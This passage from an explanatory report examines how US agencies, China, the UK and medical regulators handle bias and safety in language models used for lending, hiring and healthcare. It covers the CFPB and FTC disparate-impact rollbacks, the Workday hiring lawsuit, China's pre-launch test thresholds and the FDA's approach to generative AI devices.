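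The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July, ends the agency's recognition of disparate-impact claims under the main law against discrimination in lending. The CFPB based its decision on the law's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under statutes that mention consequences, such as a ban on acts that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, but the lending law forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex, age and other traits. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and regulators had followed that reading since 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's new reading.

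Some opponents also warned that disparate-impact claims matter most for AI-driven credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that such claims could burden AI developers and make it harder to use AI to expand credit. It argued that, regardless of these effects, Congress had chosen not to allow the claims.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in a federal court in Massachusetts. They are also challenging the rule's narrower ban on discouraging applicants and its limits on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

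The FTC followed on 7 August with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. In 2020 Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, had urged the agency to act against discriminatory algorithms under its general power over unfair business practices. The FTC now holds that this power doesn't cover discrimination at all. It will still bring disparate-treatment cases under the lending law, which require evidence of intent. In 2025 it dropped a discrimination claim against Asbury, a group of car dealers, because it had no such evidence and could have proceeded only on disparate impact.

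### Do disparate-impact rules lead to quotas?

The administration mainly argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will make the results equal by treating people differently because of their race. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives the example of the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the fire department threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that throwing them out was illegal discrimination.

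The FTC adds that almost every practice affects some group differently, which leaves agencies free to choose whom to pursue. It quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who had not had to pay the $10,000 she offered to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification, from a real case, with no disparate impact on any group.

The same pressure could apply to language models. Suppose a hiring product selects 50% of one group and 20% of another. The employer could satisfy the four-fifths rule by lowering the cut-off for the second group so that 40% are selected, but that would be disparate treatment. Gao and colleagues suspect that training overcorrected the bias in some models, but nobody has shown that fear of disparate-impact claims was the reason.

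Critics reply that unequal results alone are not illegal, as NWLC's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* stresses. A claim under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as scoring CVs with a certain product, causes the disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
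3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel wants to make the second step much easier for employers. They would need to show only that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Almost any CV-screening product would pass, because these products save recruiters time.

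The quota argument is more convincing for hiring than for lending, where approving one borrower doesn't usually mean rejecting another. Opponents of the CFPB's rule also complained that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing their results by race. The constitutional part of the argument is much weaker for age, because American courts let governments distinguish between people by age far more freely than by race. It is therefore a poor reason to deny the hypothetical bookkeeper a claim.

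### Why intent is hard to find in a model

A test of intent works well against a manager who writes that he won't hire women. But a language model can learn to mark down applicants for career breaks without anyone at the AI company, the software firm or the employer wanting it to. In a 1979 constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that definition, an employer that knew its hiring software rejected more women, and kept it because it was cheap, might not have a discriminatory purpose.

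Bias triggered by a name is less clear. It looks like disparate treatment, but if no one knew about it, a court would still have to decide whose intent mattered.

The agencies answer that disparate-treatment law also covers hidden discrimination. The CFPB's rule still prohibits lenders from intentionally using neutral-looking criteria as a proxy for a protected trait. This would cover a bank that used postcodes to exclude Black borrowers, but probably not one whose model had learned the same pattern from its data.

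The new policy may also discourage companies from looking for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) raises this concern about hiring. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that replaced a product because it selected too few Black applicants might therefore face a claim from white applicants. Supporters of the CFPB's rule asked the bureau to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own results, but it declined.

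A correspondence experiment is probably the safest test for an employer, because correcting any bias it finds makes treatment more equal. But it would miss the penalty for career breaks.

### What survives

Agencies can decide which cases to bring, but they can't repeal a statute. AGG's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* points out that the DOJ opinion changes neither Title VII nor the courts' precedents, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims unless courts rule otherwise.

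| Law | What it covers | Basis for disparate-impact claims | Federal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Race, colour, religion, sex and national origin at work | Supreme Court, 1971; written into the law in 1991 | Valid only as a sign of likely intent |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Workers aged 40 and over | Supreme Court, 2005 | Low priority |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing and mortgages | Supreme Court, 2015 | Low priority |
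| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lending of all kinds | Regulators' reading since 1977, and some lower courts | The law doesn't allow them |

A bank that uses a language model to assess mortgages therefore still has reason to test it for disparate impact, and so does a lender in a state with its own rules.

In 2024 the judge in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims continue. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, his case might have ended there.

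The applicants are now trying to extend their case against Workday. In September, Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that they were seeking class status. Their proposed nationwide classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday objects that these classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday also wants to break up the existing age claim, which would turn it into individual suits, as Mills explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Few rejected applicants could afford to sue individually, because proving disparate impact takes data on many people and usually an expert to analyse it.

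The bookkeeper would face another obstacle in parts of the country, because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. The judge in the Workday case, who sits outside those courts' jurisdictions, has let the applicants' age claim proceed.

### Truthful and politically neutral models

In July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that reflects the administration's own idea of what makes a model fair. Language models that federal agencies buy must be truthful, which includes putting historical accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In the order, Trump gives diversity, equity and inclusion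 (DEI) as an example of such an ideology. He also criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two requirements into their contracts and obtain documents from the vendor, such as a summary of the model's training and limits. Users must also have a way to report answers that break the rules. Under the order, a vendor can partly comply by disclosing its system prompt or test results, and agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding the model's parameters.

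These requirements cover what a model writes, whereas discrimination law covers how people are treated, so a model could be neutral about abortion and still give older applicants lower scores. The two aims can also conflict, because the order lists "unconscious bias" among the DEI concepts it objects to, and a provider might therefore hesitate to train its model to counteract bias in its training text. But the order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, so training a model to treat identical CVs alike should be safe.

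### How do researchers measure political bias?

Early tests of models used questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass, which asks whether someone agrees with 62 statements. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models answered differently when they could respond freely instead of picking an option. Small changes in wording also affected the answers.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as for an essay defending a Democratic policy and an essay defending the Republican alternative. Another language model judges whether both answers are equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main judge, though its own models did not score highest.

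OpenAI had estimated a month earlier that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. That percentage is low partly because the total includes answers on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans instead. On 18 of 30 political questions, people thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Democrats saw this slant too, although Republicans thought it was stronger.

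These tests define neutrality differently. Anthropic's test measures symmetry between two sides, while the survey measures whether the public perceives a slant. Neither measures accuracy. A model that attributes recent global warming mainly to human activity is accurate, but some people will consider the answer left-wing, and giving equal weight to the opposite view would make it less accurate. An agency could therefore accept or reject the same model depending on which test it chose.

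### Can Washington override the states?

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In it, he objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid a disparate impact. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to do this.

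None of these measures is a statute, and an executive order can't repeal a state law. The measures may still pressure state legislators. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, though its legislators had already been trying to amend it for two years.

Congress can override the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that laws on the use of AI would survive. Illinois could still penalise an employer for biased hiring, but California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

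In return, the draft would set national standards for transparency, audits and whistleblower protection, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. The standards focus on catastrophic risks, defined much as in California's SB 53, so they would not replace state protections against discrimination. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum protection in state laws into a federal maximum.

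Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States' general laws and their rules for companies that use AI would remain. On 19 November Trahan proposed also keeping any state law that protects people better than the federal one.

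Her position is stronger after the November elections. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), although Trump can still veto a bill. Under Trahan's proposal, somebody would also have to decide which laws protect people better. That could be difficult if, for example, a state required an annual audit and the federal law required a more thorough one every two years.

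## How do China, the United Kingdom and medical regulators go about it?

Unlike the American and EU rules described so far, China's rules set several pass marks for language models, and a company must meet them before it opens a service to the public. Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators. Medical regulators approve individual products for a stated purpose.

### China: 2,000 questions before launch

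China's Interim Measures for generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and other traits. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Filing works much like a licence, because the provider needs the regulator's acceptance before launching the service. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

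The Measures contain no figures. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that supporting documents turn the Measures into practical requirements. The current document is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and is formally a recommendation, though one of its stated uses is to support filing.

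| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, sex, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
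| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers | 20 |

The main tests cover both the training data and the finished model:

1. The provider samples each source of data before collecting it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which covers the first four groups in the table, the provider can't use that source.
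2. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and the pass mark is 98%.
3. The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions that might provoke a bad answer. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software does the same. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
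4. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should. Each sample has at least 300 questions.

The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, as well as sex, age and health, so a provider can't pass with a model that avoids these subjects altogether.

Passing is weak evidence that a model is fair, because political content and discrimination count towards the same 90% pass mark. Suppose a provider has exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 for each kind of discrimination. A model that failed all 150 questions on sex, age and ethnicity but passed the rest would score about 92.5% and pass. A model that showed no prejudice but failed all 400 questions on core socialist values would score about 80% and fail.

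Critics most often describe these rules as a form of censorship. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. It notes in the translation that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

The test is also poorly suited to hiring, because it checks answers one at a time for discriminatory content. If a model gave the fictional bookkeeper's CV a 6 and a younger applicant's identical CV a 7, neither answer would contain anything offensive. The bias would show only if the scores were compared, which the standard doesn't require. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that don't offer their AI to the public, so an employer's internal screening tool may not be covered.

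With fixed numbers, a small company knows how much testing is enough, which it couldn't learn from Colorado's old law or the EU's Article 10. Providers must also have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after important updates, which partly addresses the problem of outdated audits. But CSET, which also translated the Standardization Administration of China's final text, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

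### The United Kingdom: old regulators, new principles

In March 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles are not law, so a regulator can act on them only through powers it already has. If the bookkeeper were British, she could bring an age discrimination claim in an employment tribunal. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could examine how the employer used her personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law.

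The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that this arrangement would work only if the regulators were properly resourced and empowered. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had been stuck at £17.1 million since 2016. The committee wanted the main regulators to have common powers to demand information and test AI systems, along with penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. According to *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024), the committee also criticised the government for focusing too much on AI safety and warned of missed opportunities.

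In February 2024, the UK government promised regulators £10 million for AI skills, an amount a House of Commons committee called "clearly insufficient". A new government was in office by the time the Lords debated their own committee's report on large language models that November (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

The ICO is an example of an existing regulator overseeing AI. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. China's question bank would probably have missed both problems, because they were in the products' features and use of data rather than in offensive text. The ICO made recruitment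 a priority again in its June 2025 strategy on AI. In February 2026 it began investigating X and xAI over sexualised images of real people that the Grok chatbot had generated.

Meanwhile, Parliament gave companies more freedom to automate decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, lets them use software alone for a much wider range of important decisions about people. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

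The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how banks and insurers treat customers, has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI, arguing that its existing rules, including a duty to seek good outcomes for customers, already apply. Since 2025 it has also let selected firms test AI products in real markets under its supervision. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the financial authorities' "wait-and-see" approach could expose consumers to serious harm, and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. The criticism is fair, particularly about the need for guidance, because a bank may know that it has to treat borrowers fairly but not know how to show that a language model does so.

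The UK government now gives bias in AI less attention. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias. The institute has some of the best model testers in government, but it cannot compel companies to do anything. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one by early 2026.

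As a result, British regulators can act against a biased hiring product once somebody finds it, but none of them is responsible for the underlying model. South Korea instead passed a general statute, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. It sets requirements for "high-impact" systems, including those for hiring and lending, although the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000).

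### Medicine: approval for a stated purpose

Medical regulators start from a product's intended use, the purpose its manufacturer sells it for. A thermometer is a medical device if it is sold for checking for fever, but not if it is sold for roasting meat. The intended use also determines what evidence the manufacturer needs, because it specifies who will use the product, on which patients and for what. A model that answers any question has no such specification. As Meskó and Topol explained in 2023, it can fall outside medical regulation if nobody claims a medical purpose for it.

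American law also excludes some software that does have a medical purpose. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026, software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
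3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is easier to meet than a requirement for interpretability. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data and the validation results, which explains how the software works in general rather than why it gave a particular answer. A doctor can often check a suggested antibiotic against the patient's notes and the guidelines without knowing how the model arrived at it. The FDA doesn't apply the exclusion to urgent decisions because checking takes time, but it still assumes that a busy doctor will check.

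The FDA relaxed the third condition in January. It no longer intends to enforce its device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that the guidance reversed the agency's 2022 position on two of the uses it describes. One example in the guidance is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation. But Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that many existing policies remain and doesn't see a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

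### One model in four products

Suppose an AI company sells a language model as a general assistant, and a software firm builds the same model into a diagnostic tool. If a woman asks about stomach pain she has had for a month, the legal status of the model's answer depends on which product she uses.

| Product | Stated purpose | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Answering any question | Not a medical device, even if she asks about her pain |
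| Diagnostic tool using notes and blood results | Suggesting diagnoses to a doctor | Not a medical device, if it meets all four conditions |
| The same tool, with the ability to read scans | Interpreting medical images for a doctor | Medical device |
| Patient app | Telling patients what may be wrong with them | Medical device |

A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* made the same distinction. He could not imagine the FDA ever regulating ChatGPT itself, but could imagine it regulating a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis.

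All four products could make the same mistake because they use the same parameters. The general assistant would probably reach the most patients, yet it needs no medical approval. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. The article cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used the models for mental health.

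Nearly every large language model can discuss illness, so treating all those that can as medical devices would be impractical. But the maker's stated purpose is a weak guide to risk when the maker knows that many people use the product for something else.

### Clearing a chatbot that doses insulin

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the company describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Patients report their blood sugar by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. The language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose using limits and targets that the patient's doctor sets. This resembles the earlier suggestion that a bank use a language model to read a borrower's file and a scorecard to make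 the decision.

The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an older insulin dose calculator. The company tested its software and how people used it, but didn't have to run a clinical study. The decision summary in Innolitics' *UpDoc* calls the conversational part "UpDoc Agent" and never mentions a language model. That may explain why a health department spokesperson could tell MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. The fixed algorithm makes UpDoc much safer than a model that chooses doses, but it can't correct every mistake. If the model recorded a blood sugar reading of 280 when the patient said 180, the algorithm could work as designed and still calculate the wrong dose.

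The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may make later without a new application, such as adding languages, supporting new insulin products or raising the maximum dose that a doctor can set. The updated software must pass all its tests, and the dosing logic must always give the same result for the same data. Replacing the language model is not on the list, so the company would need a new clearance if the replacement could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company would first judge for itself whether it could.

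### What the FDA is considering for language models

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a broader approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no rules. The agency acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for its traditional testing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

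It suggests evaluating these products more like doctors, who qualify without being tested on every possible case. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that a product would first undergo standard tests of up to ten abilities, such as recognising emergencies and expressing uncertainty. One test would compare its performance across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy, which could catch some of the bias that researchers have found in medical answers. The maker would then confirm the results with real or simulated patients, for example by running the product in a hospital while hiding its answers from the staff. Riskier products would need more evidence, so one that advises on adjusting insulin would need more than one that advises on treating a poison ivy rash.

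The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the model alone. The developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about the model's training and weaknesses, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in a model they don't control.

The most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance and would benefit from an easier route, argues that a study before release tests only one version, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but patients would be exposed to those failures until monitoring caught them. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA may need new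 legal powers for such monitoring, and that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should decide what is good enough.

The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects that formal rules could take months or years, and notes that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices.

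Whether European medical device law applies also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a general assistant normally falls outside it. But the EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for recommendations that a doctor can review. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The tool that suggests diagnoses from notes and blood results would therefore probably need a certificate in Germany but no approval in the United States. In 2025 Prof. Valmed, a German product that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from vetted sources, passed this assessment and received a class IIb certificate. That December the European Commission proposed lower risk classes for some medical software.

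### What each design can detect

| Fault | China | United Kingdom | Medical regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot insults older people | Yes, if a test question provokes it | Perhaps, after complaints | Only in a medical product |
| A hiring product gives older applicants lower scores | Very unlikely | Yes, if a regulator audits it or an applicant sues | No |
| An insulin app miscalculates doses | Only if a test question reveals it | Yes, through the medical regulator | Yes, if the maker's tests cover the error |
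| A general assistant recommends fewer scans to poorer patients | Very unlikely | Unlikely, because no regulator is clearly responsible | No |

Researchers have already tested models for the last fault, but none of the three designs requires makers of general assistants to test for it.
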